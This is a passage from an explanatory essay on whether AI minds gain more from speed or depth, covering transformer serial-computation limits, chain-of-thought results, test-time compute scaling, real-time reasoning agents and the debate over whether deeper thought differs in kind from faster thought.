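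Nobody has proved that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time is inherently serial in this sense. But mathematicians have proved that many such problems are "P-complete", which means that an efficient parallel method for any one of them would yield one for every problem solvable in polynomial time. Most specialists think such a method is very unlikely to exist, and Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that it doesn't. One P-complete problem is predicting the state of a cell many steps later in Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off, where eight simple rules set each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'.

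Their wider hypothesis is that progress in reasoning, decision-making and the modelling of physical systems will need more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. The argument is strongest for physics, since colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation. They also cite an experiment in which an eight-layer network controlled a simulated humanoid better than a four-layer network that was 16 times as wide. The case for mathematics is weaker because it relies on the resemblance between school word problems and a P-complete problem. The theory concerns what happens as problems grow, and a school problem has only a handful of steps.

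Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem that is serial in the worst case can still have parallel shortcuts for most cases people meet, and that an approximate answer is often good enough. They also exclude problems that need exponential work, where the total computation matters more than its order.

### One pass through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, networks that send text through a fixed stack of layers, once for each token they produce. Each layer works on all positions in the text at once, and its results go only to the layers above. A longer prompt therefore adds mostly parallel work and makes the pass hardly any deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the longest chain of elementary operations, such as single additions or multiplications, in one pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B is at most 11,662. The length of the text accounts for only 340 of those,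 even when it fills the model's whole window. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 for the newer Gemma 4 26B A4B. A step of reasoning would normally take many of these operations.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup at position 3. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 3, then those at 3 and 5, then 1 and 4, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 5. A model allowed to write intermediate steps can write the ball's position after each swap: 1, 1, 4, 2, 5. To work out each position, it needs only the previous position and the next swap, however many swaps there are.

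A model that must answer at once has to get to 5 within a single pass. Its layers can work like the helpers with the sum:

1. One layer merges neighbouring swaps into small tables. The first two swaps together move a ball from 3 to 1, from 1 to 5 and from 5 to 3. The next two move a ball from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 1.
2. The next layer merges those two tables and finds that the ball goes from 3 to 2.
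3. A third layer adds the last swap, which takes the ball from 2 to 5.

With this method, three layers can handle eight swaps and ten layers can handle 1,024. Any fixed number of layers still has a limit on how many swaps it can handle, but a written chain can get longer to handle more.

The cup problem is parallel by Liu and colleagues' definition, because the number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps. Research on transformers often uses "inherently serial" more loosely, for problems that no *fixed* number of rounds can solve, and the cup problem is a standard example.

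Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved two results about such problems in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, a transformer that rounds its arithmetic to a fixed number of digits can solve only problems in a small class called AC⁰, which provably excludes tracking the cups. With $T$ written steps, a transformer can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates. In the proof, the model evaluates one gate per token. On each pass, it looks up the gate's inputs, computes the result and writes it down. The written result then enters the first layer as new input, so the next pass can use all the layers again.

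*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) allows slightly more precise arithmetic, enough for the model to count and keep track of positions, and examines how much the model gains from each amount of writing.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class of constant-depth circuits that can count |
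| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at most; they found no concrete problem where these steps help |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup problem |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

With the more precise arithmetic, the claim that the cup problem needs written steps depends on the unproved but widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. The positive results also depend on idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens) and a small change to the usual way of rescaling numbers between layers. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length. Most importantly, these results show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

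In practice, training does find them for small problems. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, the models were right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing among five positions. To test whether written steps help only by giving the model more to learn from, they also trained models on all the intermediate results without letting them write any before answering. Those models still failed on longer inputs.

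He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, used a similar problem with 60 possible states and measured how many steps a model can track in a single pass. A model with two layers tracked about 8 steps, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Models that wrote out every step solved problems of every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, which is chance level.

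They also erased the reasoning of larger, publicly available models. Qwen3-32B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell by 82 percentage points. On an easier set of problems, four models solved between 13% and 33% without their reasoning, and the largest did best, so a bigger model can do more in a single pass. Even with its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was not good at long chains of steps. Given the 60-state problem in words, it was right 62% of the time after four steps and 29% after eight.

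Some ways of making models faster may reduce the number of serial steps. A diffusion language model, such as Inception's Mercury models, drafts many tokens at once and refines them together over several rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that an idealised diffusion model gains no ability to solve serial problems, even from unlimited rounds. The proof assumes that the answer's complexity stays fixed, so it may not cover a model drafting a long argument. He and colleagues think the rounds could serve the same purpose as a written chain of reasoning if their number grew with the problem.

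### From reasoning to judgement

Better steps matter most when there are many lines to explore. Suppose a game offers 30 plausible moves at every turn. Looking ten moves ahead means considering $30^{10}$ lines, or about 590 trillion. A player who reliably judges which three moves are best has only $3^{10}$, or 59,049, to consider. Running a million times faster would let a machine that had to examine all 30 look only about four moves further ahead.

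The history of game programs shows both sources of depth. As Plaat (2020) explains in *Learning to Play*, most chess programs have combined search, which looks ahead, with evaluation, which scores the positions reached. The traditional search tried every move, because a harmless-looking one can hide a deep attack. Deep Blue used this design to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Go programs stayed at amateur level. A method introduced in 2006 sampled moves instead of trying them all, and Go programs became much stronger. DeepMind's AlphaGo then combined sampling with neural networks that had learned to suggest moves and score positions. In 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one.

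Training can turn the results of a long search into immediate judgement. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, the network suggested moves and the search tested them, usually finding a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then made the network more likely to suggest that move, so the next search started from better suggestions. After many rounds, the network could pick moves in a single pass that had once taken a long search to find.

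In *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking*, Saeed, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a similar loop for images. They trained a fast network to outline the handwritten digits 0 to 5 in noisy pictures, then gave it just four examples of each digit from 6 to 9. A slow module proposed outlines for new pictures, had them compete, and refined them until they stopped changing. The results were about as good as those of a conventional network trained on 6,000 examples of the new digits. The fast network also trains on the refined outlines, so later pictures need less refinement. Developers of language models do something similar when they train small models on solutions larger models worked out step by step.

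A system that was slow and deep on a kind of problem can become fast on it by doing the slow thinking in advance, during training. This works when new problems share a pattern with old ones. A model that has learned to check the colours can immediately dismiss many domino puzzles. But if He and colleagues are right, no training will let a model of fixed depth track arbitrary swaps in one pass once the list is long enough, because a single pass can perform only a bounded number of serial steps. Even where a shortcut exists, the model may learn a cruder one that works on familiar cases but fails on others.

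### The comparison with human fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often divide human thinking into System 1, which is quick, effortless and largely unconscious, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the terms popular. In an example from Saeed and colleagues, most people see at a glance that a familiar carton holds six eggs, but they have to count or multiply to find out how many are in a large tray. As small children, they presumably had to count the six as well.

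The comparison fits language models in several ways. A model can answer at once or reason first, and developers using Qwen3 can switch between the two. Quick answers are usually good enough for familiar questions. *Reasoning as a Resource* (Li and Wang, 2025) reports that systems trained to decide when to reason kept their accuracy while using 50 to 70% fewer tokens. In both models and people, practice also moves work from the slow mode to the fast one. TypeSafe AI sells a "System One" model, Jev, which answers in a single pass and is meant for jobs such as sorting requests.

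But a language model uses the same network for slow thinking as for fast thinking. The network makes the same kind of pass for every token, so its System 2 is a long series of System 1 judgements, each of which can use the text already produced. Improving the network's quick judgement therefore improves its slow reasoning too. Saeed and colleagues' program, with its separate modules, is closer to the psychological picture of two systems.

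The words "fast" and "slow" can also mislead. At the record speed of 3,431 tokens a second, a model can write a 1,000-token chain of thought in about 0.3 seconds, less time than most people need to say the answer. Li and Wang use "reasoning depth" for how much step-by-step work a model does, which they measure partly in tokens. But more writing isn't always deeper thinking, because a model can write thousands of tokens about an easy question or repeat the same steps on a hard one. People's slow thinking usually stops for reasons that have little to do with the problem, such as getting tired or losing track of what they were holding in mind. A model stops when it runs out of room for text, its operator stops paying, or it settles on an answer.

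### Deep but slow systems

A deep but slow system might be a very large model that works for weeks on one problem, with a long search behind each important step. Steinhardt estimates that a model $k$ times larger runs about $k^{0.6}$ times slower. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, it needs about 28 hours to write a chain of 10 million tokens. By this estimate, a model 100 times larger would need about 18 days. For most of that time, the system might look unimpressive from outside, because a much smaller model might give a better answer to an ordinary question sooner.

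There are good reasons to expect a slow, deep system before an equally deep fast one. The first solution to a hard problem often comes from a method that is too expensive for everyday use. Buyers will wait a month for a proof or a drug design if it is valuable enough, so developers have a reason to build the slow system as soon as they can. Its solutions can help train a faster one. Without them, developers would need another source of examples, and there may be none for problems that people cannot solve.

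This order is likely for any particular kind of hard problem, but slow machines won't necessarily come before fast ones in general. Today's models already write much faster than people, and developers may reach greater depth by giving a fast model longer chains of reasoning and better judgement. Even then, models would probably solve a new class of problems slowly at first, then faster as they were trained on the solutions. Problems that need long chains and share no pattern would stay slow to solve until hardware got faster.

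## How far extra thinking time can buy better answers

A mind with a speed factor of 1,000 can do a person's eight-hour day of thinking in about 29 seconds. It can also take the whole eight hours and do 1,000 working days of thinking, or about four years' work. How much the extra thinking improves the answer varies a great deal between problems. A thousandfold increase can turn almost certain failure into almost certain success on some problems and make no difference on others.

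### Trying again

The simplest use of extra time is another attempt. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the attempts are independent, and a reliable checker recognises a correct solution when one turns up. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ = 1%, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. If $p$ is 0.1%, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts, and in general it takes about $3/p$. A solver that becomes 300 times faster can therefore make 300 attempts in the time it used to need for one, raising a 1% chance of success to about 95%.

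If $p$ is zero, no number of attempts will help. We can't tell from a run of failures whether $p$ is zero or just very small, because a solver with a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt would probably fail its first 100,000 attempts. Whether real minds ever face problems where $p$ is exactly zero is a separate question of principle.

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, usually mixes problems with very different values of $p$. Take 100 problems, of which 20 have a $p$ of 10%, 20 have 1%, 20 have 0.1%, 20 have 0.01%, and 20 are impossible for this solver. The formula gives these totals:

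| Attempts at each problem | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 30 | 25 |
| 300 | 45 |
| 3,000 | 64 |
| 30,000 | 79 |
| 300,000 | 80 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts solves about 20 more problems, up to 3,000 attempts. After that the gains shrink, and they stop once 80 problems are solved because the remaining ones are impossible.

Language models show a similar pattern. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), Brown and colleagues found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. The survey adds that no general law yet covers every way of spending extra computation, partly because the results depend on the difficulty of the problems and the accuracy of the feedback.

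The checker matters as much as the number of attempts. Suppose a solver is right once in 1,000 attempts, and its checker accepts every correct solution but also 1% of the wrong ones. The checker then accepts about ten wrong solutions for every right one, and more attempts don't improve that ratio. Some systems have no checker and choose the most common answer instead. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, sampling more answers makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

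### Looking further ahead

A chess program can use extra time to look further ahead, though each additional move multiplies the number of positions it must examine. If that multiplier, the effective branching factor, is $b$, then examining 1,000 times as many positions adds

$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log b}$$

moves of lookahead, counting each player's turn as one move. That is about 10 moves if $b$ is 2. If $b$ is 35, roughly the number of legal moves in an average chess position, it is about 2. Good programs discard most lines early, which puts them somewhere between. With a $b$ of 6, a thousandfold increase in speed would add just under four moves.

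This may explain why computer chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line while computing power grew exponentially. Each doubling of speed adds the same fraction of a move to how far ahead a program can look. If each extra move is worth about the same number of rating points, exponential growth in speed produces steady growth in rating.

Board games are a convenient place to measure such exchange rates, because programs can play each other thousands of times and the results give a common scale of strength. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) examines programs that learned Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers by playing against themselves. Their strength, $\gamma$, grows as a power of the computation $C$ spent on training, at least over part of the range:

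$$\gamma \propto C^{\alpha}$$

The Elo rating, the standard measure of strength in chess, is proportional to the logarithm of $\gamma$, so each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of rating points. The same kind of law holds for the size of the network. These rates describe training done before a game, so they don't show how much an extra minute of thought during the game would help. But they mean that a program can reach a given strength in more than one way.

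DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known example. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, in a 2017 match while examining far fewer positions per second. Its trained judgement, like AlphaGo's, made up for the slower search.

Human chess suggests something similar. Magnus Carlsen has won world championships in classical chess, where a game lasts hours, and in blitz, where each player has a few minutes. That would be surprising if a master's advantage came mostly from long calculation. One player's record is weak evidence, though, and it only shows how he ranks against other players. Everyone could play much worse in blitz without the rankings changing.

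### Longer chains of thought

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) sorts the ways of giving a language model more inference-time compute into three groups. In parallel scaling, the model produces many independent answers, and a vote or a checker picks one. In sequential scaling, the model builds on and revises its earlier reasoning. In internal scaling, the model itself adjusts how long it reasons based on the task's difficulty.

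A longer chain of reasoning allows more serial steps, which some problems need. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, measured how much a longer chain helps. They recorded a model's internal activity during terse reasoning and during careful reasoning, and found the direction in which the two differed. Pushing the activity in that direction as the model wrote made its reasoning terser, and pushing it the other way made it more careful. "Speed" in the title refers to how briefly a model reasons, not to how many tokens it produces per second.

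One of the models they tested was a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition:

| Style of reasoning | Average tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | 8,000 | 60.8% |
| Unmodified | 10,680 | 69.2% |
| Unmodified, plus the word "Wait" | 11,323 | 68.3% |
| Careful | 14,255 | 73.8% |

The chain of thought gets about a third longer from terse to unmodified, and about a third longer again from unmodified to careful. The first increase improves results by 8.4 percentage points and the second by 4.6, so the returns are already diminishing. The gain also depends on how the model uses the extra tokens. Adding "Wait" after the model had finished, to make it reconsider, used 6% more tokens and didn't improve results.

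Muennighoff and colleagues found the same limit in *s1* (2025). Their model solved 57% of the same competition's problems with about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy did not keep rising with length under the methods they examined. It flattened out, or the method failed because the model ran out of room for text or could not control its length. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes gains that shrink and then level off as models use more computation.

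Extra thinking can still make up for a smaller model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that small models sometimes do better than much larger ones given the same total inference-time compute. But a model can be too weak to benefit from extra thinking. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested five styles of reasoning on 15 open models, ranging from 270 million to 120 billion weights. Styles that explored several branches helped on open-ended puzzles with many possible combinations, but they failed on the smaller models, which often guessed too early or did not follow instructions on how to reason.

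### Open problems in mathematics

Research mathematics tests whether extra thinking time improves answers at the limit of human ability. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. All were unsolved in August 2026, and Bloom had chosen them from the website he runs because a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. This is close to the reliable checker that the formula for repeated attempts requires.

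A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. One took 15 hours and cost $218, and the other took 16 hours and cost $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

An accidental budget increase gives a rough idea of what Astra could have done with more money. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers tracked its spending at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half the true ones. This nearly doubled the budget, and Astra's failed attempts actually cost about 550 dollars each. The extra spending produced one more solution, at 405 dollars, which the researchers left out of the score. It isn't a clean test, because Astra paced its work by a display that understated its spending.

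They also made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the problems at least once:

| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 617 |

Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that all the attempts cost over $220,000, including about $20,000 for the original run. The first two solutions therefore cost about $10,000 each, counting failed attempts, and the next three about $67,000 each. The second figure is only a rough guide to the cost of further progress, since some of the money went on solving the same problems again.

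A second or third attempt solved problems 548 and 571 after earlier attempts had failed. Adamczewski and Bloom also report 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems, between two and five on each, and none succeeded. If the average chance of success had been above about 1.7% per attempt, there would have been at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. But the average could still be 1%. If every problem had that chance, 300 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them, at up to 90,000 dollars a problem on the original budget. The same money would solve only a few problems if those few had most of the chance and the others had none.

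The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. So when Astra tried a problem again, it sometimes found a new argument and sometimes repeated an old one.

Some failures may reflect how much work it takes to write a proof in Lean. Epoch AI notes that an OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model might find the right argument but run out of money before writing it out in full.

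By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. At least some of the problems Astra failed to solve in September had therefore been solved by late October. But the count includes solutions from any solver with any budget, so it doesn't show how many Astra would have solved with more time.

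### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

With a reliable checker, an extra attempt can never spoil a correct one, but extra reasoning within a single attempt can, because the model may abandon a correct answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks that provoke this error. One kind of question states that the reader has an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two.

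Claude Opus 4 answered almost all of these correctly with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the distractions were pieces of computer code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% on questions with five distracting statements.

The evidence that longer reasoning itself caused worse answers is stronger for Opus 4 than for R1. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model how much to reason. In the other, they set no length and compared the model's shorter and longer answers to the same question. Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning in both versions, but R1's large drop appeared only in the second. R1 may have reasoned longer when its attempt was already going wrong, in which case the length didn't cause the errors.

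The written reasoning suggests how the errors arise. It often included the simple answer at some point, then returned to the distractions and attempted to use everything in the question. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by the distractions, and on the version with code its accuracy rose with a larger reasoning budget. But it had trouble with trivial questions that looked like famous paradoxes, apparently because it treated them as the hard problems they resembled. Its accuracy rose when added distractions weakened the resemblance.

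Longer reasoning also hurt when models had to predict grades without any worked examples. They started from sensible assumptions and drifted towards plausible but irrelevant factors. A few examples largely corrected this. There was no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025 on tasks they had designed to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use. The most likely explanation is that more time amplifies whatever approach a model has adopted, helping a sound one that needs more steps or checking and giving a bad one more chances to go wrong.

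### When the world does not wait

In the tests so far, the problem stays the same while the model thinks. For a driver or a game player, the situation may change before they reach a decision. In principle, an agent should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in its next action outweighs the harm from the delay. It can rarely calculate either, so designers need a workable rule for when it should pause to think.

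Lin and colleagues used their steering method to vary the style of reasoning within a single answer. At each token, their program compares the prediction the model's early layers would make with the final layer's. A large gap suggests the model has reached something difficult. If the gap exceeds the average for the last eight tokens by 1.5 or 2 standard deviations, depending on the model, the program steers towards careful reasoning. Otherwise it gradually steers back towards terse reasoning. Across four models and four sets of questions, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.26 percentage points and cut token use by 8.56%.

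The adaptive rule was better at saving time than at getting the best answers. With it, the 32-billion-weight model solved 70.7% of the 2024 competition problems, slightly more than it solved unmodified but less than the 73.8% it solved when reasoning carefully throughout. The questions didn't change while the model worked on them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rule would work in a changing situation.

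In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents on three games that keep running while the agent decides what to do. In one, the player crosses a busy road. In another, a growing snake has to reach food before the food disappears. In the third, the agent shares a kitchen with another cook. The researchers measured time in tokens, and a typical game advanced one step for every 8,000 tokens the agent produced.

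The AgileThinker system runs two models side by side. The slow model plans continuously, working from the situation as it was when the plan began. The quick model runs in the last part of each step and chooses a move based on the current situation and whatever the slow model has written so far. Because planning continues while the system acts, AgileThinker never has to decide when to stop and think. Its designers only have to decide how much of each step to give the quick model. About 5,000 tokens worked best for the road-crossing game and about 2,000 for the other two games.

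On a scale where 1 is the best score, the quick model alone fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder, while AgileThinker fell from 0.88 to 0.50. The slow model alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time for each step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, and AgileThinker fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The advantage remained when the researchers used a real clock:

| Game | Quick model alone | Slow model alone | AgileThinker |
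|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Shared kitchen | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Each step on that clock lasted six minutes because the models produced about 21 tokens a second. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 222 tokens a second, would produce 8,000 tokens in 36 seconds. At the record speed of 3,431 tokens a second, that would take just over two seconds. Faster hardware lets agents like these think just as much in a world that moves faster.

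Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a single small model to make the choice itself. The model practised on games that kept running while it reasoned, and it received updates as it did so. It had plenty of time at first, and the training gradually reduced it. When the time between updates shrank from 400 tokens to 50, the model lost 18% of its reward on the kinds of task it had trained on, while a version of AgileThinker built on the same small model lost 60%. The comparison puts AgileThinker at a disadvantage, because its original tests used much larger models and allowed at least 4,000 tokens a step.

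Training in real time made a large difference. In the snake game at 50 tokens per update, a model trained only on games that paused while it reasoned scored 0.02. Training on real-time games raised the score to 0.55, showing the model new developments while it reasoned raised it to 0.60, and gradually reducing the time allowed raised it to 0.85. No one had to write a rule for when the model should think, but it may be difficult to say what rule it learned.

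Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, used an explicit rule in the shooting game Doom. A small, fast model makes a decision every half second. A larger model starts thinking in the background only when one of five warning signs appears:

- The fast model has had low confidence for three decisions in a row.
- The player has barely moved for five seconds with no enemy in sight.
- At least three of the last six commands have failed.
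- At least 80% of the decisions in the last 15 seconds have been the same.
- The player has reached no new area for 15 seconds.

When the larger model finishes, its plan overrides the fast model's choices for a while.

Handing over decisions worked well when the game was paused. Bailo compared the models' choices with those of a program that labels the right move by fixed rules. One small model's choices matched the program's 56% of the time. When the larger model took over the 30% of decisions about which the small one was least confident, the match rose to 75%. Some of this gain came from picking the best combination after seeing the results. When Bailo chose the model and the share of decisions on some games and tested them on others, the match was 13 percentage points higher than when the same share was handed over at random. Two of the most accurate small models gained nothing, because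 their confidence was a poor guide to which decisions they would get wrong.

In live play, none of the 33 games reached the exit. Bailo also tried replacing the larger model's thought with a fixed command to explore whenever a warning sign appeared. The player covered as much of the map but died about twice as often. With only three games for each variant, even that difference could be due to chance.

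One problem was delay. In the versions that stuck to the larger model's plans, each plan was based on the state of the game typically 9 to 29 seconds earlier. Hardware ten times faster would cut this to between one and three seconds. The other problem was missing information. Bailo had told the larger model that some doors need keys, and it often treated ordinary closed doors as locked. The game's description showed that a door was closed but not whether it was locked, so the model had to try the door to find out, however long it thought.

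## Whether deeper thought differs in kind from faster thought

A dog will never prove a theorem, however much time it has, so some minds clearly face problems that more time would not help them solve. It is less clear whether people do. On one view, a superior machine could have thoughts that no person could ever have. On another, people would eventually reach all the same thoughts, given enough time and good enough tools, and the machine would only reach them sooner.

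### Dogs, tunes and missing abilities

Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. A dog's mind running a million times faster would live those years in under nine hours. He evidently expected the answer to be no, because the dog would only have more of the thoughts it already has. The world's several hundred million dogs together live about a thousand years every minute or two, with no sign of a human insight. This is weak evidence, because a single dog that lived a thousand years could build on its own memories.

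Dogs also lack language, so they can't pass on what they learn. Perhaps people owe their achievements mostly to accumulated knowledge, so we can learn little about individual minds from the comparison. But Bostrom points to isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who have skills far beyond any other animal's even though they don't live in a large society. He admits that this evidence is hard to interpret, because even a small band inherits knowledge from many earlier generations.

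Vinge expected a human-equivalent mind running a million times faster to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed would be about 57,000 years of thought. He also wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. If so, speed alone would eventually stop producing new ideas in people as well. This is a guess, since nobody has observed a mind of that age.

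Hutter points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are likewise more intelligent than worms. He can't say exactly what makes the difference, but mentions technology, consciousness and control over the environment as candidates. His examples show that existing minds differ in more than speed. He finds it plausible that another such step exists above people, but this is an extrapolation from the examples.

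According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom likens quality superintelligence to the difference between people with and without a particular cognitive ability. People with congenital amusia, for instance, can't recognise or hum a simple tune, although they generally function normally. Perhaps everyone likewise lacks abilities that a machine could have. The guide suggests that a machine might have dedicated software, as powerful as human vision, for subjects where people must rely on slow general reasoning.

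But a person with amusia could identify a tune by measuring the pitch of each note and looking up the sequence. For this task, the missing ability would only slow them down. It would probably hinder them more if they wanted to compose, because they would have to measure and look up every phrase they considered.

### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who helped found quantum computing, holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He therefore expects an artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, to have the same range as people and no more. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

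1. The brain is Turing-complete. Given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any computer can run.
2. Any limit that hardware puts on human thought is therefore a limit of speed or memory.
3. People can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. Special hardware makes no difference. If love or mathematical insight depends on a particular part of the brain, that part is itself a computer, which exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest. A device that sent the same signals would do the same job for someone born without that part.
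5. This leaves only the possibility that some concepts are beyond people for a reason other than hardware. Anyone who claims this must explain why. Without an explanation, the claim is as arbitrary as saying that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago.

On this view, Vinge's comparison with a dog doesn't apply to machines and people. Deutsch thinks that people acquired the ability to create explanations in a single jump, and that animals don't have it at all. He would agree with Vinge that a thousand years of a dog's thought would produce no human insight. But they disagree about whether any mind could be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Deutsch even thinks that an ape's brain could hold a human mind, although installing one would require intricate changes to its neurons and would be highly immoral.

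Patel, who has also written an essay against the universal-explainer view, raised several objections in the interview. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that such a large group can't all have defective brains. He said they lack the ideas and the motivation, and compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

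Patel then brought up identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that twins might share some unidentified trait that leads different parents to treat them alike. This reply is weak because it requires a trait that researchers have missed but parents in separate families all respond to. But his main argument doesn't depend on it, because inherited differences in IQ could be differences in speed and memory, which step 2 allows.

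Patel's example of a cat is harder to answer. The cat climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, apparently to test a theory about how the door opens. If a cat has a limited amount of creativity, people may have a larger amount that is also limited. Deutsch answered that evolution has given cats a sophisticated program that works even in places no cat has seen before. He sees no creativity in the cat's behaviour because another cat with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances. But an exact copy of a person might also do what the original did. Deutsch's argument requires creativity to be all or nothing, and the cat's behaviour doesn't settle whether it is.

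Deutsch concedes some practical limits. He accepts that people would need longer than the age of the universe to solve some cases of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. He also accepts that no computer could simulate the whole universe, because it would run out of time and memory. He treats these limits as separate from the question of what a mind can compute in principle.

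### Computing without understanding

Step 1 concerns running a program, which is different from understanding what it does. A clerk could in principle run the language model Gemma 3 27B using pencil and paper. One token takes roughly 27 billion multiplications, one for each weight. At ten seconds per multiplication, without a break, the clerk would need about 8,600 years per token. Even if the clerk lived long enough to finish and made no mistakes, they would learn nothing from an answer written in a language they couldn't read.

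The philosopher John Searle used a similar thought experiment, the Chinese Room, to argue that a program could hold a conversation without understanding it. Philosophers still disagree about whether the room as a whole understands. The person in the room doesn't understand the conversation, and only that person matters for the question of what people can understand.

Deutsch himself separates understanding from computing. If the laws of physics contained a function that no computer could evaluate, he says, people could still write it as $f(x)$ and understand its properties. Neither ability requires the other, since the clerk can compute something without understanding it. So the universality of computation can't by itself show that human understanding is universal.

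So most of the conclusion rests on step 5, which is a reasonable demand on someone who says that a particular idea is beyond people. But failing to explain a limit doesn't show that the limit isn't there, since dogs have limits that no dog could explain.

Deutsch could reply that the clerk should add the program to their own brain instead of running it on paper. Someone would then understand the answer, but it might not be the clerk in any useful sense. Hutter argues that the artificial part of an augmented brain would come to dominate and eventually make the biological part unnecessary. A dog with enough added hardware and software might also understand calculus, but we would learn little about dogs from that.

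### Computable and feasible

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects that all computation is equivalent only given unlimited time and memory. No real computer or person has either. Nobody could follow an argument from beginning to end if it took 300 years to read. A team could divide it up, but no member would know the whole of it. Writing things down helps with storage, but a person can still consider only a few of the written items at once.

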